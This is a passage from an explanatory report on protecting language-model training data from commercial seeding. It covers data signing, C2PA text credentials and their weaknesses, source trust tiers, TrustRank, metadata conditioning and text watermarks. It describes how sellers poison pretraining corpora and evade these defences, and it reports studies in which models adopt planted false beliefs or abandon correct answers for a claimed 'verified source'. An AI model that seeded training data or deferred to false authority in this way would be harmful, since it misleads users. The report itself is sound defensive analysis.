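Both defences depend on moderators recognising a bad edit. Obscenities are easy to spot, but a sentence that favours one air purifier and cites a published test might stay for months. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could choose quiet articles or make changes that look valid to human readers. Randomised snapshots will therefore probably work better against vandals than against patient sellers.

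### What the security agencies recommend

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued much of this as official advice. CISA's *AI Data Security* notice announced it, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the full text. The advice is not legally binding, and it mainly addresses organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

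The agencies ask curators to attach a hash to all the raw data they list, to download it again from time to time, and to remove or flag anything that has changed. Curators should also certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. Organisations that publish snapshots should randomise the order or freeze edits long enough for moderators to review them.

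Organisations that use the data should examine a dataset before taking it in, sign it on arrival, and discard any download that fails its hash check. They should then keep the data in a signed database to which staff can only add entries, so that a changed file becomes a new entry with a note of what changed. They should verify the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. The agencies also advise them to consider requiring outside suppliers to certify formally that their data and models are free of known compromised data.

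The advice for web crawls is much weaker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre text notes that a crawl has no trusted curator to notice bad edits and no original version to hash. It suggests trusting information only when it appears on many different websites, and it advises organisations that cannot examine crawled data properly not to use it for now. The first suggestion could easily backfire against commercial seeding, because the bicycle brand in the Chinese network published through so many accounts that many sources would seem to agree on its claims.

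### Linking a finished model to its data

Signed files are of limited use if a developer can train on other data undetected. Several research systems try to extend the chain of records to the trained model.

Atlas, a prototype from Intel Labs, runs each pipeline step inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor sealed off even from the machine's operator. The software hashes the step's inputs and outputs and signs the record with a key generated inside that environment. Each record also includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a checker can trace a model back to its datasets. Atlas writes these records in C2PA, a format first used for photographs and journalism, and stores them in an extended version of Sigstore's log. In early tests it added less than 8% to training time, but the tests covered only fine-tuning, which takes far less computing than pretraining.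 Spoczynski and colleagues also say that support for attesting graphics processors, which pretraining relies on almost entirely, is still limited.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove a statement about its data or model without revealing either, and they rely on mathematics rather than special hardware. Proving every step of training is usually too slow. One method needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and current language models have billions. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) avoids this delay by proving only that the changes in a fine-tuned model are tied to a dataset that some authority has signed. The paper reports tests on an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with 800 medical examples. Producing a proof took between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds in the main tests, but the paper gives 122 seconds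 in a comparison with other systems, so the true time is unclear. Because the proof skips the training steps, it is also poor evidence that the developer used no other data.

The most practical system for pretraining so far comes from Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*. Training consists of a long series of small updates to the model, each based on one batch of text. At every update, their software records short fingerprints of the batch and of the model before and after, and adds them to a signed chain. It then repeats a random sample of the updates to check that the declared data really produces the recorded result. Suppose a dishonest contractor corrupts k updates, and the software repeats each update with probability q. In a simplified version of the calculation, the chance of catching at least one is

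1 − (1 − q)^k.

Repeating 1% of updates (q = 0.01) gives a 92% chance of checking at least one of 250 corrupted updates, and a more than 99% chance with 500. At that rate, the system trained a 2-billion-parameter model with at most 1.19 times the usual time and 1.11 times the memory. For a large training run, 19% more time could cost millions of dollars. The guarantee also assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the attesting program. Liu and Sharma protect the program by disguising its code, but a determined developer might get around that.

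The most useful feature against commercial seeding is letting outsiders check whether a particular text was used in training. With such a system, the researchers who mapped the Chinese network could check which of its articles a model had trained on, and perhaps document the first confirmed case of seeding through pretraining. The check looks for matching text, so it would miss articles that a developer had paraphrased before training. It is harder to verify a developer's claim that it left the articles out, and Liu and Sharma's method can do so only when the checker has access to both the model and its training data.

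### Removing seeded text after exposure

The obvious objection is that signing data does not keep advertising out of it. A website can sign a paid ranking, just as a software publisher can sign a malicious program.

Advocates accept this but reply that the record becomes useful once somebody exposes the seller. The agencies' guidance likewise recommends provenance records partly because they help identify the sources of maliciously modified data. Carlini and colleagues also argue that public logs of each dataset's contents would help curators find and remove bad entries over time.

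To remove a single article, a developer needs an index of documents as well as files. The index would hold each document's hash, address and crawl date, and a pointer to the original page in the archive, which usually names the account that posted the document even when the address does not. It could also keep the addresses of near-copies that deduplication removed. None of this would have to appear in the training text. At 200 bytes per document, an index of the 9.7 billion documents left after Olmo 3's deduplication would take up about two terabytes, and one covering all 38.8 billion that passed its filters would take up about eight. An organisation that trains large models could easily store either.

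With such an index, a developer that receives a list of exposed accounts can find the training files that contain their articles and leave those articles out of the next corpus. The attestations also show which existing models trained on those files. An attestation for the paraphrasing step would record which original each paraphrased page came from. Without these records, the developer would have to search the whole corpus for wording that resembles the exposed articles, and would probably miss many paraphrases.

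Removing the articles has limits even when the records are complete. A model already trained on them keeps what it learned until the developer retrains it or corrects it in post-training. Records also trace documents rather than claims, so an index would not find other sites that repeat Yesilyurt's invented statistics.

The biggest limit is that somebody has to expose the seller first. Suppose investigators expose the sources of half the seeded passages before the next training run, and the index finds 90% of those passages. The developer then removes 45% of all seeded passages, so r = 0.45 in the earlier formula, and the average seller needs about 1.8 times as many attempts as before. Exposed sellers, for whom r = 0.9, need ten times as many unless they open new accounts, which the Chinese network could presumably do easily.

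## The case for content credentials on text

In a signed pipeline, the crawler's operator signs first, so the signatures cannot identify a seller who seeded the text before the crawl. Advocates of content credentials want publishers to sign their own pages so that a crawler can check the publisher's identity before the text enters a corpus.

Publisher signatures would help with expired domains. A seller who buys a review site's lapsed domain doesn't get the old owner's signing key, so the next crawler would find the signature missing or changed. Signatures could also help with republished articles. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news organisations, argues that a credential stays attached to the content, so anyone who finds it on another site can trace it to its publisher. A web address is less reliable because deduplication may discard the original address.

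### What a manifest contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group led by companies such as Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes the main standard. It calls each credential a manifest. According to C2PA (2025), a manifest has three parts:

- The assertions are statements about the content, such as which software produced it or which earlier files went into it. Every manifest must include a list of actions ("created", "edited", "published") and a hard binding, which is a hash that ties the manifest to one exact piece of content.
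- The claim gathers the assertions into a single record.
- The claim signature is a digital signature on that record. If anyone changes an assertion or the content afterwards, the check fails.

The signer also supplies a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds the signing key. Browsers use the same kind of certificate to recognise a bank's website. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities whose certificates it accepts. A manifest can also include a timestamp from an independent service, which keeps the manifest valid after the certificate expires. It can also include evidence that the authority had not revoked (cancelled) the certificate.

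For the purifier article, the assertions might record the page's hash and the fact that a publishing system created the page on 3 March. None of the standard assertions covers payment, but the format allows custom ones, so publishers could agree on a field for sponsored text.

The claim signature usually identifies software rather than a publisher. IPTC says that only tools now sign manifests, and that the publisher's name goes into a separate identity assertion, which the publisher signs with a second certificate. A crawler that checked only the claim signature might identify the company whose signing product processed the purifier article, but not the article's publisher. IPTC knows of only one commercial product with built-in support for the arrangement it recommends.

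### Attaching a manifest to text

A plain text file contains only characters, so it has no separate place for a manifest as an image file does. In February, C2PA (2026) announced version 2.3 of the standard, which added support for plain text. Encypher, a company that sells signing services and maintains free text-signing software, describes the three methods in version 2.4.

A web page's manifest goes in the head, the part of the HTML that holds information about the page. The publisher can embed the whole manifest there in a script element or use a link element to point to a manifest stored elsewhere. The link is the standard's preferred method, according to the documentation for writerslogic's *c2pa-html*, a free software library.

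In structured text, such as program code or Markdown, the manifest or its address goes in a comment that other software ignores, between fixed markers that show where it begins and ends.

In plain text, the signing software appends the whole manifest as a run of invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally select a particular form of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can represent one byte. The text looks the same, and the manifest survives copying and pasting. If a manifest were 5,000 bytes, it would add about as many invisible characters as there are letters in a 1,000-word article. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another free library, the C2PA standard recommends this method only where no other is feasible.

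People who maintain Unicode objected to C2PA's use of variation selectors. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told the Unicode Technical Committee in January that C2PA was using valid characters in a way that broke the standard's rules for them. They recalled that when the committee recently considered a proposal for control characters to declare AI involvement, reviewers answered that such information belongs in markup and that invisible control characters can break searching and other text processing. Constable and Hadley conceded that this answer only partly applies to C2PA, because its design tries to avoid disrupting search. They also suggested that the EU's AI Act, which requires AI providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way, could be adding to the urgency.

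The committee discussed the matter on 21 January. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026) record concerns about fragility, security and conformance, and a remark that text with embedded metadata is by nature structured data. But the committee also recommended a formal liaison with C2PA and asked its editors to clarify which uses of variation selectors break the rules. If the clarified rules exclude C2PA's use, the makers of text-cleaning tools will have a good reason to delete the characters, which would also remove the credential.

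### A signed article on its way into a corpus

Suppose the publisher of the purifier article signs the finished web page and stores the manifest at a separate address. The hash covers every byte of the page, so the page can stop matching its credential before a crawler fetches it. Many sites use a delivery network that may collapse spaces or change the style of quotation marks. According to the writerslogic documentation, any such rewriting breaks the match by design. A new reader comment also breaks it if the site writes comments into the page's HTML. The publisher can sign the page again, but the new signature also covers the comment, which a seller may have planted.

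The crawler then saves the page with its link to the manifest, but it doesn't save the manifest itself unless the operator programs it to. By the time a developer uses the archive, perhaps years later, the manifest may no longer be online. Embedding the manifest in the page avoids this problem but makes the page larger.

Extraction with a tool like Resiliparse removes the credential by discarding the page's head, including the link or script element. Putting the manifest back would not help, because the publisher signed the HTML and the developer now has only the text.

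| Method | What the hash covers | What breaks the match | What extraction does to the manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | The page's exact bytes, except the script element if the manifest is inside the page | Any rewriting of the HTML | Removes it |
| Structured text | The file's raw bytes | Any reformatting | Usually removes comments from web pages, but may keep them in code |
| Plain text | The visible text in a standard form | Any change to the wording, punctuation or spacing | May keep it, but often changes the text around it |

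The plain-text method allows for one kind of normalisation. Unicode can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the checking software converts both to the same form before it computes the hash. Other routine cleaning, such as replacing curly quotation marks with straight ones, still breaks the match. An extraction tool also breaks it by adding a headline or readers' comments to the article.

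Invisible manifests that survive extraction would also cause problems. A filter that rejects documents full of symbols might reject a signed article. Two copies of the same article with different manifests would have different hashes, so exact deduplication would keep both. Any selectors left in the corpus would become useless training tokens. A developer would therefore want to remove even an intact manifest from the text.

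It makes the most sense for the crawler to check a credential when it visits the page. The crawler's operator would need to store the page's original bytes, the manifest with its certificates, the result of the check, and the date. After extraction, the operator would sign an attestation linking the publisher's identity and the page's hash to the hash of the extracted text. The signed pipeline could then carry the publisher's identity through the remaining steps.

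Storing the credentials would be affordable. In an index of Olmo 3's 38.8 billion filtered documents, a 32-byte publisher identifier for each document would add about 1.2 terabytes, and a 5,000-byte manifest for each would add about 194 terabytes.

C2PA also has a way to recover lost credentials. The publisher deposits the manifest in a public repository, and anyone who finds the content without its manifest can search by fingerprint, a kind of hash that tolerates small changes. But C2PA recommends in its implementation guidance that a person review fingerprint matches, and nobody can do that for billions of pages.

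### Weaknesses in the standard

A signature that survives all this is useful only if the check behind it is reliable. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026) describes itself as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. The team came mainly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and included a researcher from the US National Security Agency. By the team's reading, the standard's only security claims are that approved checking tools can detect tampering with the credential and can detect changes to the file outside any region the signer chooses to exclude.

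The researchers argue that a provenance system needs three further guarantees. The signer and the checker should agree on when the file was signed, all approved tools should give the same result for the same file, and any change to the file should be detectable. They conclude that C2PA provides none of the five guarantees.

Most of the problems come from the rules around the signatures rather than the cryptography. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional. After somebody used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid. The researchers also replaced timestamps without detection. An image from an Arizona government trial passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later,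 although the file had not changed. C2PA certifies products largely on what their makers report, without examining the code. Version 2.3 of the standard includes some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4 addresses none of their remaining concerns.

These problems are less serious for web text. The excluded region of a photograph can contain its location, which the researchers altered undetected. A signed web page excludes only the script element, or nothing if the manifest is stored elsewhere, so an attacker has much less to tamper with. Expired certificates and unreliable timestamps also matter less if the crawler checks each page on arrival and records the date itself. An operator can require its crawler to check whether certificates have been revoked, and the crawler needs to check each certificate only occasionally, not for every page.

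A valid credential can still mislead. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 images with AI and added an invisible watermark that identified them as synthetic. They then signed the images with manifests that recorded only an edit in a photo program and omitted the field for AI origin, which C2PA's guidance calls for when a tool creates content. The signatures were valid and the watermarks were detectable, but the manifests contradicted the watermarks.

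Checking the credential and the watermark together correctly classified all 3,500 of the researchers' test images, including compressed and cropped ones. False credentials should work on text too, since a seller can sign a machine-written "expert review" as ordinary editorial work. Checking both signals would expose the review only if the model had left a watermark that survived editing.

### Who signed, and whether it is honest

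Even a flawless standard would show only who signed a text. C2PA says that its credentials do not establish whether the information in them is true. IPTC verifies news publishers for its list without judging the quality or truth of what they publish. A certificate for an identity assertion costs from hundreds to a few thousand dollars a year, which an agency with paying clients can easily afford. The agency may not need one, because it can pay a respected news site to run its article, and the site will sign the page under its own name.

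Advocates can reply that a seller who signs becomes easier to trace. Once investigators expose one article, a developer can find everything else signed with the same certificate. Suppose investigators expose any given article with probability x, independently of the others, and a seller signs a articles with each certificate. The chance that they expose a certificate is then

1 − (1 − x)^a.

Accounts in the Chinese network published an average of about 235 articles each. If each account had its own certificate and investigators exposed 1% of articles, they would expose about 91% of the certificates. A seller could reduce that risk to about 10% by signing only 10 articles with each certificate. But if a certificate costs $500, this would raise the certificate cost per article from about $2 to $50, in a trade where a post can cost about a dollar. Investigators can already trace articles in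 the same way by account name, but a new account is usually free.

Revocation is a weaker part of the reply. Authorities revoke certificates mainly because somebody has stolen or misused a key, and C2PA's rules don't make undisclosed advertising a reason for revocation. Revocation also doesn't affect work signed earlier, because validation under the C2PA (2026) specification depends on whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing. A developer would do better to keep its own list of signers it no longer accepts, which it could apply to old and new articles without waiting for an authority to act.

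A compulsory sponsorship field would strengthen the case for content credentials. Publishers of paid rankings can currently say nothing about the payment. With the field, they would have to either disclose it or sign a false statement, and a signed falsehood would be good evidence for a regulator or a developer.

The reply works best for websites that sellers run themselves. Much of the Chinese network's output appeared on large platforms, which would sign the pages themselves, so the signature would identify Baidu, for example, rather than the agency behind the account. To make sellers traceable, platforms would have to verify their account holders and add those identities to the manifest. They have little reason to do this work to protect other companies' training data.

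### How much text is signed

Very little published text seems to carry a credential. No public count of signed articles appears to exist. Web archives from before 2026 contain almost no text signed in these formats, because the standard did not yet support it. C2PA reports more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, but that figure does not measure how much content is signed. IPTC's list of public uses includes cameras, phones, photo editors, AI-generated media and a French television news broadcast, but no publisher that signs the text of its articles.

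The closest available figure is for images, which C2PA has supported for much longer. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* page reports manifests in 15 of 6,845 images collected from websites by July 2026, or 0.22%, up from 0.09% in May. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. The certificates on the other 11 belonged to the software makers OpenAI, Adobe and Canva, so they did not identify the publishers. One of the 15 images no longer matched its manifest, and another had an expired certificate.

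More signed text would not necessarily mean more text that developers can use. A related specification lets publishers include a signed refusal of AI training in the same manifest. News organisations that object to training may use it, while sellers who want models trained on their articles have reason not to. The signed text that remains available for training could therefore contain a larger share of promotion than signed text as a whole.

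IPTC hopes that a missing credential will eventually be enough reason to doubt a piece of content. Text is far from that point, and a developer that excluded unsigned pages now would have almost nothing left to train on. It could still use valid credentials to confirm who published a page, though they are not evidence that the publisher is honest.

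## The case for sorting sources into trust tiers

Advocates of trust tiers would sort sources into classes and decide, for each class, how much of its text the model trains on and how soon. This is a middle course between refusing unsigned text and accepting everything. Publishers would not have to sign anything or change their sites, so a developer could start with the web as it is.

Developers already grade web text when they sample it, but mostly by how it reads. Trust tiers would add information about the publisher to that grading.

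### Four tiers and their effect on the mix

A source's weight is the fraction of its text that goes into training. At a weight of 0.5, the pipeline picks a random half of the source's documents. The table sketches a four-tier scheme. Its last two columns contain invented figures for a worked example.

| Tier | Typical sources | Weight | Share of all text | Seeded share within the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
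| Full weight | Vetted publishers with an identifiable owner who controls what appears | 1 | 30% | 0.01% |
| Reduced weight | Established sites and accounts that nobody has vetted | 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Waiting period | New sites and accounts, and domains that have changed hands | 0 for a year, then 0.5 | 15% | 0.5% |
| Exclusion | Exposed accounts, and sites that mainly publish paid articles | 0 | 5% | 5% |

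If a tier has weight w, holds a share x of the text, and has a seeded share s, the seeded share of the final mix is

S = Σ(w·x·s) / Σ(w·x).

Without tiers, every source has a weight of 1 and 0.38% of the mix is seeded. Excluding the worst sources lowers this to 0.13%, and also holding back the new ones lowers it to 0.07%. Together, these steps remove 20% of the developer's text. Halving the weight of the unvetted sites removes another 25% but only lowers the seeded share to 0.05%, because those sites are not much worse than the average of what remains. With these figures, a developer would gain more from finding the bad sources than from giving less weight to every unfamiliar one. Halving would help more if the unvetted sites contained much more seeded text.

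Giving a source less weight also does little to deter sellers. A seller whose articles count for half needs to publish twice as many for the same effect, which is a small expense at about a dollar a post.

The waiting period gives moderators and investigators time to work. Suppose they expose seeded accounts at a steady rate, after an average time τ. A wait of length T then catches a share

1 − e^(−T/τ)

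of them. If exposure takes a year on average, a six-month wait catches 39% and a one-year wait 63%. A patient seller can register domains early and let them age, so the wait achieves nothing unless somebody is looking for sellers in the meantime. It also means that the model learns about new products later, although an assistant can still look them up through search.

### Working out whom to trust

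People could vet the largest sites by hand. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most common 0.2% of domains supply about 42% of the DCLM corpus, and the top 2% supply 65%. The other 98% of domains are too numerous to check individually. Developers could consult published ratings such as *CRED-1* (2026), an open dataset of domain credibility meant to counter misinformation. But a site that reports the news accurately can still sell space to advertisers.

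Search engines faced the same problem twenty years ago, when spammers built pages to win higher rankings. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, started from the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. In their method, an expert vets a small set of sites, and trust then spreads from those sites along links. Each page divides its trust equally among the pages it links to, and some is lost at every step. The scores satisfy

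t = αMt + (1−α)d.

Here t is the list of trust scores, M spreads trust along the links, and d assigns starting trust to the vetted sites. The factor α, usually 0.85, is the fraction of trust that is passed on at each step.

Consider four pages: a testing laboratory that an expert has vetted, a magazine, a seller's ranking of air purifiers, and a hobbyist's blog. The blog links to the laboratory, and the laboratory links to the magazine. The magazine links to both the laboratory and the seller. Nobody links to the blog. The equations are

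- blog = 0
- laboratory = 0.85 × (blog + magazine/2) + 0.15
- magazine = 0.85 × laboratory
- seller = 0.85 × magazine/2

Solving the equations gives the laboratory a score of 0.235, the magazine 0.200, the seller 0.085 and the blog 0. Without the magazine's link, the seller would also have scored 0 instead of ranking above an honest blog.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on pages crawled by the search engine AltaVista, which they grouped into 31 million sites. They examined 1,250 sites by hand and accepted 178 as trusted starting points, in part because each had an identifiable authority controlling its contents. They then compared TrustRank with PageRank, an older score that measures a page's importance from its links without any vetting. They used each score to sort the sites into 20 groups, from highest to lowest. Almost 20% of the sampled sites in PageRank's second-highest group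 were spam, compared with almost none in TrustRank's top five groups.

The results were much weaker lower down the ranking. Keeping only the top ten groups excluded 45% of the good sites, and 86% of the sampled sites that remained were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. About 43% of all sites had no incoming links, so the method gave them a score of zero. Links can therefore help a developer choose which sites to give full weight, but they are poor grounds for excluding the rest, many of which are simply small.

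### What spammers did next

Spammers were already exploiting links when the TrustRank paper appeared. They posted links on unmoderated message boards, so that good sites pointed to bad ones. They also set up "honey pots", pages that offered something useful, such as copies of software documentation, but hid links to spam. Some copied an entire web directory, and these copies ranked very high among the candidates for vetting. The researchers therefore discarded every candidate that the major directories did not list, which left about 7,900 of the 25,000. *Topical TrustRank*, a later refinement, notes that no method detects all kinds of spam at once.

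Search engines came to treat links differently depending on who placed them and why. In 2005 Google and its main competitors introduced "nofollow", a label for links that search engines should not count as endorsements. In 2019 Google added separate labels for paid links and for links in users' posts. Since 2024 it has also penalised sites that let outsiders publish pages to exploit the site's standing in search.

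The link labels are in a page's HTML, so a developer could use them to find paid links and user posts before extraction discards the HTML. But the labels depend on the honesty of the site's owner, and they don't help when respectable sites link to bad material in good faith. TrustRank would count the many links to Yesilyurt's invented statistics as evidence that the statistics are trustworthy.

### Comments, open forms and earlier snapshots

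A single trust tier for each page is too crude when strangers can write on the page. Graf and colleagues suggest three remedies, which a developer would have to apply before or during text extraction.

The extraction tool could separate readers' comments from the article. Comment software leaves recognisable code in a page, and the researchers found WordPress on 85% of the pages they counted with comment systems, so a few rules would cover most cases. The pipeline could then drop the comments or filter them more strictly. With tiers, a developer could include a newspaper's article at full weight while holding back its comments for a year. Forums are harder to sort because they consist entirely of users' posts. A developer would have to grade their accounts individually or accept a lower weight for the whole forum.

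The pipeline could also give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts. In the same count, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or 23%, let people post without an account. Some of those sites may have protections against automated posting that a crawler can't detect. Giving these pages less weight would hinder mass commenting by software but would miss most of the seeding investigators have documented, which came from sellers with accounts on Reddit, Baijiahao and similar platforms.

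The third remedy is to compare snapshots of the same page over time. Suppose a purifier review has 40 comments in one crawl and 46 in the next, and all six new ones praise the same brand. The pipeline could hold back those six and keep the rest. It could also flag an article whose text changed after years without an edit, because the edit might be a paid insertion or the work of a new owner.

Olmo 3's pipeline keeps the latest copy of near-duplicates. Keeping the earliest copy instead would favour text from before the GEO trade existed. It would also preserve errors that the publisher has since corrected, so a developer might keep the earliest copy only for pages that changed in suspicious ways.

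### Training with the source attached

Tiers require the developer to decide how much each source counts. The developer could instead show the model where each document came from and let it learn which sources are useful.

Gao and colleagues put the domain name in front of each document, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org", for the first 90% of pretraining. The model had to predict only the text after the name. For the last 10%, they removed the names so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Without the final stage, the model averaged 50.3 when users gave no domain name, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training.

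The names also let users steer the finished model. On a test of common sense, the model scored 7.3 points higher when the question followed a trivia site's address than when it followed the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. A developer might reduce seeded preferences by having the model answer as if it were writing for a trusted site, but nobody seems to have tested this on commercial seeding.

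These gains don't show that the model learned which sources to believe, because the average score stayed the same when the researchers replaced every domain name with a random string. They suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or that it may simply be better at organising what it learns when related documents share a label. Only learning to prioritise useful sources would protect against sellers.

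Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) provide some evidence for trust tiers in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models on invented biographies. Seven-eighths of the tokens were junk, made up of biographies of so many other people that the models almost never saw the same one twice. The junk reduced the models' capacity for the useful facts by as much as a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special token before each useful document, the reduction was only a factor of two, although the training data did not explain what the token meant. However, the junk did not contradict the useful facts, whereas a paid ranking competes with honest reviews.

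*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports a more direct test. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements that linked made-up aliases to famous people. One random tag, the reliable one, marked statements that agreed with the other training examples, and another marked statements that contradicted them. The model then trained on new, accurate statements with one tag or the other, and learned more from those with the reliable tag. The difference was small and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. In one test, the model learned even more from statements with a tag it had never seen before, which the researchers could not explain.

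Other experiments are less encouraging for developers. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on false documents, each of which began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The warning weakened belief in outlandish claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones. The models easily recognised that the documents were false when asked directly. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) also found that models came to believe claims that their training documents flagged as false. According to a news report on that work, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this happened even when the documents appeared to come from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website.

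The random tags may have worked because they predicted something the model could check against the rest of its training data, while a warning in plain English gave it nothing to check. Commercial seeding looks more like the case of the plain-English warning. "This purifier is the best for small rooms" is plausible, and few other documents will clearly contradict it, so a model has little chance to learn that the seller's site is unreliable. All of these experiments on belief used fine-tuning, and pretraining on thousands of documents from each source might teach a model more about those sources.

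The label also needs enough detail. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that a model given full web addresses or fine-grained quality scores performed as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinarily trained model did after 100 billion. A quality score with only three levels gave no noticeable gain when it came before the text. A label with four trust tiers would probably be too coarse as well, so a developer should show the model the domain and use the tiers for sampling. Even domain labels may hurt performance on shopping questions, which are often short. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, on artificial grammars, models trained with such labels did worse when the prompt was short.

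Source labels might eventually help trace a seeded preference. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explores whether models can learn to cite documents they saw during continued pretraining without searching for them. If this became reliable, an assistant that recommended a purifier from memory could name the page it learned the claim from.

### Buying space on a trusted site

The purifier's maker can avoid all of this by paying a respected magazine to publish its ranking. The article then appears in the main text of a vetted publisher's page, at an address with years of history. In the TrustRank example, a link from the magazine gave the seller a score of 0.085, but an article on the magazine's own site would share the magazine's score of 0.200. The amount of such paid text that reaches training corpora is unknown. Graf and colleagues left sponsored articles out of their study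 of advertising because publishers control what they accept and such placements would be hard to arrange on a large scale.

A trusted name also influences models when they read text during a conversation. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that seven of eight models changed 45% to 88% of their initially correct answers when told that a "verified source" supported a wrong one. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, although repeating the less credible claim could reverse this preference. Training models on labels such as "vetted" might strengthen this deference and make placements on vetted sites more valuable, which is another reason to keep the tiers out of the text given to the model.

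Advocates of tiers can reply that such placements cost more. Suppose an ordinary post costs $1 and an article in the magazine costs $100, and both are equally likely to pass the filters. If the developer excludes ordinary posts, a budget of $10,000 buys 100 articles instead of 10,000 posts, which is as bad for the seller as a defence that removes 99% of its attempts. If the developer only halves the weight of ordinary posts, $2 of posts would still carry the same training weight as one $100 article, so the seller would go on posting. The price is also less of an obstacle for agencies that already buy such articles to influence live search.

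Developers could also grade parts of a site separately. Many publishers put sponsored articles in their own section or mark them in the page's code. A pipeline that checks for these signs before extracting the text could exclude those articles without lowering the trust tier of the site's news reporting. However, this would mostly filter out honest advertisers, since paid articles that aren't marked would stay in the data.

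A developer could look for those by auditing its trusted sites. If 2% of a site's articles are paid for, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor still has to recognise it, which is hard when the text doesn't mention the payment. A test purchase would be more conclusive. Agencies have to tell clients where their articles will appear, so a developer or a research group could ask for price lists, buy a few placements for an invented product, and demote the sites that publish them without marking them as paid. Liu and colleagues' order cost only $14, although established news sites would charge more.

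Demotion protects the corpus but probably won't persuade the magazine to stop selling space. A site loses visitors when it falls in search results, but it can't easily measure any loss when a developer drops it from a training corpus. Some publishers already block training crawlers and would be glad to be left out.

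## The case for judging the text itself, with watermarks and filters

A paid ranking in a respected magazine can pass every check on its source, but its wording may still reveal that it was paid for. Advocates of content inspection would test every page the same way, whoever published it. Sellers have made this inspection easier by relying on machines. A program wrote the Apollo-9 articles, a language model invented Yesilyurt's 50,000 pages in a day, and accounts in the Chinese network reused titles and repeated one brand's claims hundreds of times.

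A developer could look for signs that an AI wrote a page, and for signs that many pages make the same claim on one seller's behalf. A watermark, the statistical pattern that some AI models leave in their output, can be strong evidence that AI was involved. Because the pattern is in the choice of words, it survives text extraction, unlike a C2PA credential on a web page.

### Counting green tokens

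A language model writes one token at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and uses them to draw the next token at random. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues showed how to hide a pattern in these draws. Before each draw, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary into a "green list", which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a "red list" with the rest. It then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. The bonus makes a green word more likely where several words would do equally well, but it rarely changes anything where only one word fits. The lists change at every step, so no particular word becomes noticeably more common.

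Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. In a passage of T tokens written without the key, about γT will be green by chance. The test measures how far the actual count, s, exceeds that number, in standard deviations:

z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)).

Suppose the two lists are equally long (γ = 0.5) and a 200-token passage about air purifiers contains 140 green tokens. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.1, so z is about 5.7. By the formula, unmarked text would score that high roughly once in 130 million passages. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of z > 4, for which the formula predicts 3 false alarms per 100,000 passages. The true rate is higher, according to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), so a developer would have to measure it on real web text before testing billions of pages.

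Longer passages are easier to identify. If 70% of the tokens are green, as in the example, z equals 0.4√T. A 100-token passage scores 4, which just reaches the threshold, while a 50-token comment scores only 2.8.

### SynthID-Text and the secret keys

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method now in wide commercial use. The software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, instead of adding a bonus to some tokens. After "this purifier is", the candidates might be "quiet", "compact", "quiet" and "efficient". The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign numbers to each candidate. The candidate with the higher number wins each match, and the winner of the tournament becomes the next word. More rounds make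 the pattern stronger. To detect the watermark, the software recomputes the numbers for every token in a text and averages them. Marked text scores above chance.

In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the open-source version on two openly available models. The watermark affected the quality of prose no more than changing the random seed did. Detection was close to guesswork on code, which leaves the model few free choices. Product articles are prose, so the method suits them well.

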